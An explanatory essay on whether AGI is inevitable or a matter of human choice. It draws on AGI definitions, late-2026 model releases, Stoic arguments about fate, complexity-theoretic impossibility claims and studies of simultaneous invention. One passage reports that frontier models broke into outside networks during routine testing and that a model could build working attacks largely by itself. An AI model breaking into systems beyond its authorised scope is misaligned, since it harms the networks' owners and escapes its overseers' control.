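# Is AGI inevitable or a matter of choice? The arguments, and what AI companies' beliefs about its arrival contribute

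## The dispute and the people in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies are trying to build it, and many people working on it say it will arrive whatever any one company or government does. Others say it will arrive only if those companies keep choosing to build it and governments keep letting them.

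Whether people think AGI is inevitable affects what they do now. A government that thinks it is unavoidable will prepare for it, and perhaps try to build it first, while one that thinks it is avoidable can ask whether to permit it at all. An engineer who thinks AGI is coming anyway has less reason to turn down a job building it.

### What the term covers

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This economic test requires a system to do most paid work better than people do, without someone directing each step. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object in *Unsocial Intelligence* that the test carries a value judgement, since it treats unpaid work as less important.

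*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers an academic alternative based on cognitive abilities instead of jobs. It defines AGI as an AI with the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten broad abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition on which psychologists base many intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. The paper gives OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) a score of 27 and GPT-5 (2025) a score of 57. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has learned from recent experience.

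Suppose a system earns full marks on nine abilities and zero on that one. It scores 90, so it is not AGI by the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, who discuss this case and describe the system as having a form of amnesia. But a firm could store the system's notes in files and feed them back at the start of every task. If the system then did most paid work better than people, unsupervised, it would be AGI under OpenAI's charter. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such workarounds hold up on tasks with weeks of accumulated context, so whether this system could do most paid work is an open question. A system can also meet their definition but not OpenAI's. A machine with only the all-round abilities of a well-educated adult would score 100 but do worse than human specialists at chip design or contract law.

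Something close to this happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on Astra as the moment AGI was created. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tests how efficiently AI systems learn in unfamiliar puzzle environments. It called Astra the best model it had ever tested but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra had scored 99.9% on the foundation's test with a set-up specific to OpenAI and 62.7% with the neutral one. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that both runs used the same model. The runs differed in how much of its earlier reasoning the model could keep between moves.

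Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) noted that he gave no definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Astra did not meet the conventional definitions. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, OpenAI's Greg Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that the term had become marketing.

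Some researchers had objected well before then that the term has no fixed meaning. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the shared word gives an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in a 2026 essay that this vagueness didn't matter in the past. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. When it was far away, every part of it lay in the same direction. She places today's systems inside the cloud, past some definitions of AGI and well short of others.

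*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of AGI definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Three other families did not, and the economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The scoring is one author's own and rests on sources from 2024 and 2025, so it is more useful as an illustration of the disagreement than as a measure of it.

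Any claim that AGI is inevitable has the same problem. By the loosest definitions, AGI already exists and there is nothing left to prevent, so the dispute is meaningful only under more demanding ones. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, goes further and argues that crossing any AGI threshold would not abruptly change AI's effects on the world. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AGI, distinguishes weak AGI, which is at about average human level, from full AGI, which autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or above. Most people who argue about inevitability have something close to full AGI in mind.

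Superintelligence, a stage beyond AGI, is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Many expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues use the name "Recursive AI" for the complete version, in which no human researcher takes part.

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of the day. They need compute above all, meaning the chips and processing used to train and run AI models. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Chief*.

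### An old expectation

The idea that machines will inevitably succeed people is much older than today's AI companies. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". Butler observed that machines were improving faster than people, as the programmer Fernando Borretti recounts in *On Inevitability* (2026), and concluded that their supremacy was only a matter of time. He also urged his readers, perhaps not seriously, to destroy every machine at once, which seems inconsistent with believing that the outcome was certain.

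I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design an even better machine, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. That machine could design a better one in turn, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first of these machines before the end of the twentieth century. He described it as the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the exponential growth of computing power to predict human-level AI by 2029.

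Neither argument quite shows that AGI must come. Good's mechanism starts only once the first machine exists, so it doesn't explain why anyone has to build that machine. Kurzweil's curve records progress made while people kept paying for faster chips, and it doesn't show that they have to continue.

### Three positions

The boldest modern statement of inevitability comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all jobs. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, to a first approximation. Physics and prior discoveries determine what people can build and roughly in what order. Incentives ensure that somebody builds whatever is both possible and very useful. An AI that fully replaces workers has an advantage over any tool that assists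 them, because a firm can run a thousand copies without finding a thousand people. So a company that declines to build it leaves the business to a rival, and a country that declines to use it falls far behind.

On this view, the only real choice is whether to hasten the outcome or wait for others to bring it about. Examples of delay are weak evidence against this position, because Barnett and colleagues grant that bans and regulation can slow a technology down but deny that they can keep a decisively useful one from ever existing. Their claim also covers physical jobs such as cleaning rooms, which AGI as defined above does not include.

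Garrison Lovely, a journalist, took the opposite side in the Guardian in July 2025. The article's opening, which he reprinted in his newsletter, Obsolete, responds to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told the New York Times in 2019 that technology happens because it is possible. Lovely argues that technology is "the product of deliberate human choices". He concedes that powerful forces influence those choices, but says people can shape the forces and have done so before. He concludes that no technology is inevitable, even one as tempting as AGI. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) reviews his later book on the industry's race to replace human workers and how to stop it.

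Borretti adds that few people can build AI, which may be the best reason to believe this of AI in particular. Advancing the frontier takes hundreds of billions of dollars, the same researchers move between the same employers, and by his count only two companies, both in one city, are at the front. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. Two is probably too low. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) counts three big American laboratories and lists a new flagship from Alibaba in China beside theirs. Still, there are few enough serious contenders that a government could name them all, which was never true of, say, the people who could copy a piece of software.

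Many people who work on AI safety take a third position between these two. They think AGI is coming, but that its pace and form are still open. Borretti, who rejects this view, describes organisations that announce superhuman AI within a few years and see their job as making it go well. The case for the view is better than he allows. Its supporters accept the argument from incentives for the long run, but deny that it settles what to do now. If delay is possible, as even Barnett and colleagues say, then policy can help determine whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. The later date would give people twenty more years to learn how to control such systems and to write laws for them. People may also have some say over what they build, such as whether AI systems assist workers or replace them.

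Both other camps object. Barnett and colleagues say the choice between assistants and replacements is a false one because replacements will win in the market. In his July 2026 post "We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence", Lovely objects to pacing, the policy of deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it. He called a large letter from the AI industry a welcome step that did not go far enough.

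### What AI systems can do in late 2026

Good and Kurzweil were writing about machines that nobody knew how to build. Present systems are much closer to AGI, though unevenly. Between 9 and 18 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google released Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic reports, in figures that TecAdmin collected, that Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer. But two of the newest models score little more than half on AutomationBench, which tests a fairly ordinary kind of office work, carrying a business workflow through many steps. In Anthropic's own table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%.

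Outside testers find the same unevenness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared the new models on 206 tasks from eleven valuable fields, including biology, law and chip design. Another of the fields is recursive self-improvement, which testers now score as a skill. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that the same model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

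None of this amounts to nearly all cognitive work, but it is enough to do damage. According to Business Standard, OpenAI judged that the September version of Astra could find unknown security flaws and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. The company restricted the most dangerous of these abilities to a small group of vetted users. Live Science reported that frontier models had broken into outside networks during routine testing, and that OpenAI had abandoned its planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. People who think AGI is a matter of choice can cite OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1, while those who disagree can cite how soon it released another model.

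### The companies' part in it

Frontier developers have a direct part in this. In its charter, OpenAI calls the timeline to AGI uncertain but treats AGI's development as something that will happen. It says it will try to build AGI itself, and that it must stay at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough to address AGI's effects on society. Borretti puts the executive's reasoning more bluntly: AGI is inevitable and coming soon, so we had better build it first and build it right. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable".

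Warnings about AGI can speed its development, just as enthusiasm can. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a critique of the industry, contends that the people most vocal about AGI's existential dangers have done as much as anyone to accelerate it. A reader of the companies' forecasts therefore has to ask how much of a prediction is about the world and how much is about what the company intends to do, since the same company is spending money to build AGI and gives the prediction as its reason.

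## What "inevitable" can mean

Someone who calls AGI inevitable may be making any of five claims, and they differ a great deal in strength:

- AGI is physically possible.
- Someone will build AGI some day.
- Someone will build AGI by a particular year.
- Someone will build AGI whatever any single company or government does.
- Someone will build AGI whatever all companies and governments do together.

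If someone will build AGI by 2040, then someone will build it some day, which means it must be possible. But AGI could be possible and never be built, or be built only after 2040. The philosopher Jerry Fodor remarked that flying pigs are also possible in principle, and *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes him against people who move from "possible" to "inevitable" without an argument.

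The implication between the claims about what companies and governments do also holds in only one direction. If AGI will arrive whatever they all do together, it will arrive whatever any one of them does, but the reverse doesn't follow. Suppose five companies can each build AGI and all intend to. No single company can prevent AGI by dropping out, because the other four will carry on. But if all five drop out, perhaps because a law applies to all of them, nobody builds it. An engineer who says "it will happen without us" may be right about their own company, but that is no reason to think such a law would fail.

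A confident forecast doesn't show that people lack a choice either. It is safe to predict that most shops will open on Monday, although their owners could keep them shut. The claim that everyone together couldn't prevent AGI is false if taken literally, because nobody would build it if everybody stopped working on it. People who make that claim must mean that nothing companies and governments could realistically do would prevent AGI, so they have to say what is realistic.

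### With unlimited time

Borretti objects that "inevitable" covers the whole future of humanity, and that almost anything will happen over so long a period. Human extinction is inevitable in this sense, he points out, if only because of thermodynamics. People may be right that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence in a million years, he argues, but it doesn't follow that anyone should build superintelligence now. He compares that inference to reasoning that you might as well die today because you will die some day.

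Borretti suggests replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Someone might then claim that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. He rejects both claims because progress depends on a few companies spending a lot of money. This dependence is decent evidence that governments could prevent AGI for five years if they wanted to. It is weaker evidence that they could prevent it for fifty years, because the cost of building AGI might fall far enough for many more groups to afford it.

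A claim with a date can also be tested. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts him as a forerunner of today's believers in a technological singularity, a point when progress becomes so fast that human affairs can't continue as before. His date has passed, which would not count against him if he had said only "some day".

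In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives a more careful version of the undated claim, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. He conjectures that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He allows that funding decisions affect which capabilities come first, but he expects the neglected ones to arrive eventually, either by an indirect route or because general progress makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

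Bostrom describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to achieve. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent ban on AGI while other research continued would be an exception of the second kind. The conjecture is therefore a real challenge to anyone who hopes to ban AGI permanently, but Bostrom presents it as a conjecture and says that a reader can find it plausible and still look for exceptions.

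The conjecture also leaves the question of choice open because it applies only if research continues, which depends on people funding it and doing it. Bostrom says that one can accept the conjecture and still believe that research will effectively cease before it is complete. Ending all science would be a terrible way to avoid AGI, but the conjecture doesn't rule that out, and it includes no date. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it, so a society could learn how to build AGI and decide not to run one.

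Fisher and Severini contrast Bostrom with Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer who asserted in 1983 that the singularity was inevitable. Vinge thought nobody could yet predict the technical process that would bring it about, and that this was "not important". Fisher and Severini call this the strong position. They class Bostrom's as weak, because he thinks continued progress and the feasibility of superintelligence are both likely but not guaranteed. Some disputes about inevitability are between people who think AGI is certain and people who think it is very likely.

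### Inevitable under every policy

To be useful to a decision-maker, a claim that AGI is inevitable has to include a year and mean that policy won't make much difference. AGI is inevitable by year T if the chance of AGI by T is close to 1 under every feasible policy π, meaning one that people could realistically adopt (P(AGI by T | π) ≈ 1).

A high probability of AGI doesn't by itself make AGI inevitable under this definition. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive by 2040 if governments do nothing, and certain not to if they enforce a ban. If there is a 95% chance that they do nothing and a 5% chance that they enforce a ban, the probability of AGI by 2040 is 95%. But the outcome depends entirely on what governments do, so AGI by 2040 is not inevitable if the ban is feasible.

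Whether AGI is inevitable therefore depends heavily on which policies count as "feasible". Someone who thinks a treaty between the United States and China is impossible excludes a policy that might greatly lower the chance of AGI, which makes inevitability far easier to establish. Two people could agree about what every policy would achieve and still disagree about whether AGI is inevitable, because they disagree about which policies are politically possible.

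A simple model shows how time and policy interact. Suppose the chance that someone builds AGI in a given year, if nobody has yet, is always h. The chance of getting through one year without AGI is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. So the chance that AGI arrives by year T is 1 − (1 − h)^T. The values of h below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real one.

| Yearly chance of AGI (h) | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 500 years |
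|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2% | about 10% | 63% |

Suppose the yearly chance of AGI is 20% if companies race without restriction, 2% under strict regulation and 0.2% under an enforced worldwide ban. AGI within ten years is then far from inevitable, because policy can lower the chance from 89% to 2%. However, strict regulation mostly delays AGI, making it unlikely within ten years but still more likely than not within fifty.

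Preventing AGI is much harder than delaying it. To keep the chance of AGI within fifty years down to about 10%, governments in this example have to cut the yearly chance a hundredfold and hold it there for all fifty years. If they enforce the ban for only ten years and the yearly chance then returns to 20%, the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 89% by year 20, ten years later than it would have without the ban.

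If h stays constant at any value above zero, AGI becomes practically certain given enough time. This is the mathematical form of Borretti's objection. A ban that worked for centuries and a policy of doing nothing would both lead to AGI "some day", so AGI's eventual arrival is almost no evidence about whether the ban is worth having.

The real yearly chance would probably rise over time. If chips get cheaper and knowledge spreads, the same ban becomes less effective each decade, much as Bostrom's reasoning suggests. Suppose the yearly chance starts at 0.2% and doubles every ten years. The chance of AGI within fifty years is then about 47%, compared with about 10% if the yearly chance stayed at 0.2%. Governments would have to keep tightening the ban to prevent that rise.

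The yearly chance could also fall. If it starts at 20% and halves every year, perhaps because people come to regard building AGI as unacceptable, the total chance levels off at about 35%. Unlimited time therefore guarantees AGI only if the yearly chance doesn't shrink too quickly.

### Fate and causes

Policy may affect whether anyone builds AGI even if the laws of physics already settle which policies people will adopt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism roughly as the view that, given how things are at one time, natural law fixes everything that happens afterwards. This differs from fatalism, the view that at least some events will happen no matter what we do. If determinism is true, it is already settled both whether governments will act and whether anyone will build AGI, but the first may determine the second.

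Ancient philosophers had a standard example of the confusion, which they called the idle argument. Cicero sets it out in *de Fato* (*On Fate*), written in 44 BC. The argument is that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One of these is your fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor. They called it idle because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

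The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. He replied that some outcomes are fated together with the actions that produce them. The translation on The Logic Museum uses the word "condestinate" for such events. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he must still sleep with a woman. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent. And if the patient is fated to recover by calling the doctor, the call is fated too.

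"AGI is coming, so there is no point in regulating it" is the idle argument again. Like Milo's match, AGI depends on other things happening first. Engineers have to write the software and investors have to pay for the chips, and regulation can affect both. Chrysippus accepted that some facts hold whatever a person does, and gave the day of Socrates' death as an example. Someone who thinks AGI is like that has to explain why every realistic policy would still lead to it. Competition between countries might be a reason, and so might a tendency for different inventors to converge on the same machine, but determinism doesn't imply that different policies would have the same result.

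Carneades, a sceptic who led Plato's old school, the Academy, did not accept Chrysippus's answer. He argued that if earlier causes produce everything, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. Since something plainly is in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. Scholars still argue about this. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that a later version of the idle argument does count against the Stoics.

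Carneades's worry, however, is about whether we are free. The patient has a better chance with a doctor whether or not the decision to call one was free. Similarly, a government deciding whether to regulate AI needs to know what effects regulation would have, and it can find out without first solving the problem of free will.

Philosophers also disagree about how to define fatalism. *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (Blog of the APA, 2019) agrees with Chrysippus's reply but denies that fatalists must believe that human actions have no effect. It holds that fatalism differs from determinism because fatalism makes no reference to causes. The definition that matters for AGI is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's, in which the event happens no matter what we do.

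Some modern writers come close to fatalism. The encyclopedia's article traces the fatalist's guarantee to sources such as the will of the gods or a purpose built into the universe. Fisher and Severini report that Kurzweil calls the singularity our "destiny" and sees it as part of an increase in order that began with the Big Bang. Borretti dismisses such appeals as superstition. He adds that the trends people cite as evidence that we are destined to build superintelligence would equally support other futures, such as uploading human minds to computers, and that these futures exclude one another.

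### Whether anyone can build it

People deny that AGI is inevitable for two different reasons. Some say nobody can build it, at least in the foreseeable future, and others say people can build it but don't have to.

Van Rooij and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers, offer a mathematical argument that nobody can build AGI. They accept that human thinking is a kind of computation, so some program could in principle behave like a person, but they argue that nobody could find it in a realistic amount of time.

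They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia has error-free data on what people do in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, within a fixed limit on size, that meets a very low standard:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random is |B_s|/|B|. The program has to beat that chance by a small margin, ε(n), which may shrink as the situations get more complex, though not too fast. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time, provided the chance of success is not negligible.

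Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the time and data required become astronomical as situations approach real-life complexity. They call the result the Ingenia Theorem and prove it by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved intractable. In that problem, someone receives samples of data and must decide whether a small, efficient program can predict the data perfectly or no program of that size can do noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

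Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could run it several times on the data from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the best resulting program on fresh samples. The answer would be "perfect" if the program beat guessing and "chance" otherwise. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so the fast learning method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore reject the claim that AGI is both inevitable and close. They conclude that any system companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks like a human mind.

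Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, replies that the proof switches from one kind of data to another. Dr. Ingenia's data are meant to record human behaviour, but the data in Perfect-vs-Chance can be almost anything. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn human behaviour quickly but fail on the artificial data, and there would be no contradiction. The proof does work for arbitrary data, but then it shows only that machines can't learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

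Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out something machines can already do. If "human-like behaviour" is replaced with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, the same proof implies that machines can't learn to do that, but they had learned to by 2012. He explains the mismatch partly by inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to pick up some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for instance, seem to suit images. Nobody knows whether some method suits human behaviour equally well, and no proof has ruled it out.

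A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour does include the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts this because human working memory is limited. People do long calculations with pen and paper, and if the data include the written steps, learning may become easier. He doesn't rule out a repair, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But his central objection looks right, and unless someone answers it, the theorem doesn't show that AGI is out of reach.

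Even a repaired theorem would not apply to some kinds of AGI. Dr. Ingenia has to reproduce human behaviour, whereas OpenAI's economic test doesn't require a system to behave like a person. Chess programs beat the best human players without playing like them, and a machine might likewise do accounts or design chips without working as people do.

Van Rooij and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that AI systems' performance could not scale up to human level. Since then, AI systems have become good at operating computers and solving some extremely hard problems. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses an article in which the philosopher David Danks and his co-authors argue that AGI already exists "by reasonable standards".

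None of this refutes the theorem directly. Van Rooij and colleagues expected AI systems to be impressive, and hold that rigorous testing will always expose large differences from human behaviour. The newest models do poorly at ordinary office work, which fits that view. But they say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, which makes it hard to see what result would change their minds. Their argument is a poor basis for predicting what AI systems will be unable to do.

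The other way of denying inevitability could still work even if all of this fails. Borretti thinks that superintelligence is possible and that people should refuse to build it. He ends by contrasting human action with the movements of the planets, which are inevitable. This is a little hasty, because human action can also be very predictable. To show that AGI need not arrive by a given year, he has to identify a policy that governments could realistically adopt and that would keep the probability of its arriving by then well below 1.

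The two denials also lead to different advice. A government that believes nobody can build AGI has no reason to restrict it, and if that belief is wrong, the government will have missed the years when restriction was easiest. If it instead believes AGI is possible but avoidable, it has to keep acting for as long as it wants to avoid AGI.

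## Does technology follow a fixed course?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a course that human decisions hardly alter. The Mechanize essay by Barnett and colleagues is a recent and unusually bold defence of it. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the valley floor. Their argument has five premises:

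1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so people can make them only in a certain order.
2. Once an invention becomes possible, someone soon makes it, and often several people do.
3. Societies that have no contact with each other arrive at the same basic technologies.
4. People always end up developing a technology that offers large and quick advantages.
5. Full automation is such a technology.

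They conclude that someone will build AI that replaces workers entirely, whatever people choose now.

Inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, but people who can grind lenses don't have to make telescopes. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago argues that people with a given stock of knowledge can still choose what to develop next. For example, they can build bigger shields without first building bigger arrows. Drago runs an AI start-up, Workshop Labs, that wants to help people compete with automation, so he has a commercial interest in the question too. The other premises have to show that this freedom to choose is small.

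### Inventions made twice

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium. They dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passed an electric current through the solution. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran the first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain a month later.

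The timing was even closer for the telephone. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an invention still in progress, for an almost identical design. The patent office recorded Bell's application as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's caveat as the thirty-ninth. The legal battle that followed cost millions of dollars and lasted until 1879, according to the technology writer Brian Potter, quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025).

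In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people made at about the same time. At least six men claimed to have run the first electric railway. "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" they asked. Kelly (2010), who quotes the passage, thinks such cases suggest that technology converges in the way biological evolution does.

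The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases and proposed in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple. On his view, the discoveries made only once need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again.

Such lists prove that people can make the same discovery independently, but not that they usually do. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that tried to measure how often it happens. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the figure for a whole project is about 2.5%. A study of a nearly complete archive of protein structures found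 that several teams had worked independently on 2.9% of the structures. Between 1998 and 2014, the American patent office issued 1,329 rulings on rival claims to an invention. Even if all of these were cases of independent invention, they would make up only about 0.02% of patents.

Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If there is a 3% chance each year that someone else makes the discovery, the chance that nobody has made it after twenty years is 0.97^20, or 54%. But more people look for a discovery if they expect it to be important. The most popular group of proteins in the archive drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance is therefore 10%, that figure falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main areas of knowledge would have developed much the same without any particular discoverer, but the finer details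 would not. He thinks the discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

A newer study, *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), is limited to 12,564 influential papers, each of which had largely displaced the earlier paper it built on. It treats each group of papers that displaced the same earlier paper as a multiple discovery. Merton's model implied that the sizes of these groups would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups almost never occur. The study found far more large groups than the model implied, which fits Clancy's point that some problems attract many researchers.

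They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, but they define independent discovery loosely. Their examples include two 1953 papers on the double helix of DNA, one by James Watson and Francis Crick and the other by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model.

AGI's importance is about as easy to see in advance as any invention's could be. The evidence therefore supports one of Barnett and colleagues' claims, that no single inventor or company is essential. Without Hall, the world would still have got cheap aluminium from Héroult.

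Simultaneous invention doesn't show that a joint decision to stop a technology would fail, because nobody tried to stop all the rival inventors at once. If Britain had banned jet engines in 1937, Germany would still have had von Ohain's, but an agreement that bound both countries would have stopped both engines. Such an agreement was unlikely in 1937 because the two governments were hostile to each other, not because two engineers had had the same idea.

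In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and many investigators are paying attention to the problem. Determinists tend to leave out the condition about attention. A government can't easily remove knowledge, but it can do a lot to discourage investigators, for instance by cutting their funding or making the work illegal.

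### How soon inventions follow

Some inventions come long after they become possible. In another passage that (Roughly) Daily quotes, Potter cites the historian Joan Bromberg, who found that the science and technology behind the maser, a forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Potter suspects that such delays are common.

Barnett and colleagues give an example of a short wait from AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the compute needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The essay doesn't show the calculation, and revenue is a rough guide to compute because it depends on chip prices and includes sales to buyers outside AI.

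Even if the dates are right, we would expect a two-year wait both if inventions follow automatically once they are possible and if one company had already decided to train the largest model it could afford. The example therefore doesn't support one explanation over the other. The starting date also depended on human choices, since Nvidia made those chips because customers were willing to pay for them.

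GPT-4 depended on the transformer as well as on chips. Google researchers published this design for neural networks in 2017, and Drago argues that publishing it was not the most profitable choice for Google. He adds that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return, and that most people there did not expect ChatGPT to succeed when the company released it. He estimates that choices like these brought general intelligence decades closer.

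A determinist can answer that other people would have made similar choices once chips were cheap enough. Clancy's figures for important ideas make this plausible over twenty years, but not over two. If one company's decisions can move AGI's arrival by a decade, at least the date is a matter of choice.

### Societies that never met

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list features the Aztecs and the Spanish nevertheless shared, including irrigation, rectangular street grids, the concept of zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare this to the way vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, separately evolved camera-like eyes.

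Drago replies that spiders have eight eyes, and that his opponents chose their examples badly. They include the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made, but the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys and never used them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago points out that people can push a wheelbarrow. The Incas had llamas, but loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead of harnessing them to carts. In *No True Scotland*, Maas collects other surprising cases where premodern societies diverged, and argues that the workable branches of technology are broader and more numerous than people tend to assume.

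Clancy describes research on a more recent case, the First World War, which largely cut off scientists on one side from those on the other. The topics of their papers drifted further apart in each year of the war. The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis said in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for twenty years and that nobody in the United States could help. When he asked a mathematician from the Soviet Union, he learned that people there had done a great deal of work on such problems.

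This is evidence against the idea that everyone makes the same discoveries in the same order, but weaker evidence against the idea that everyone makes the most important ones. American mathematicians didn't publish noticeably more papers or collect more citations after Soviet work reached the United States. Clancy suggests this may be because the biggest ideas had already crossed the border or both sides had found them.

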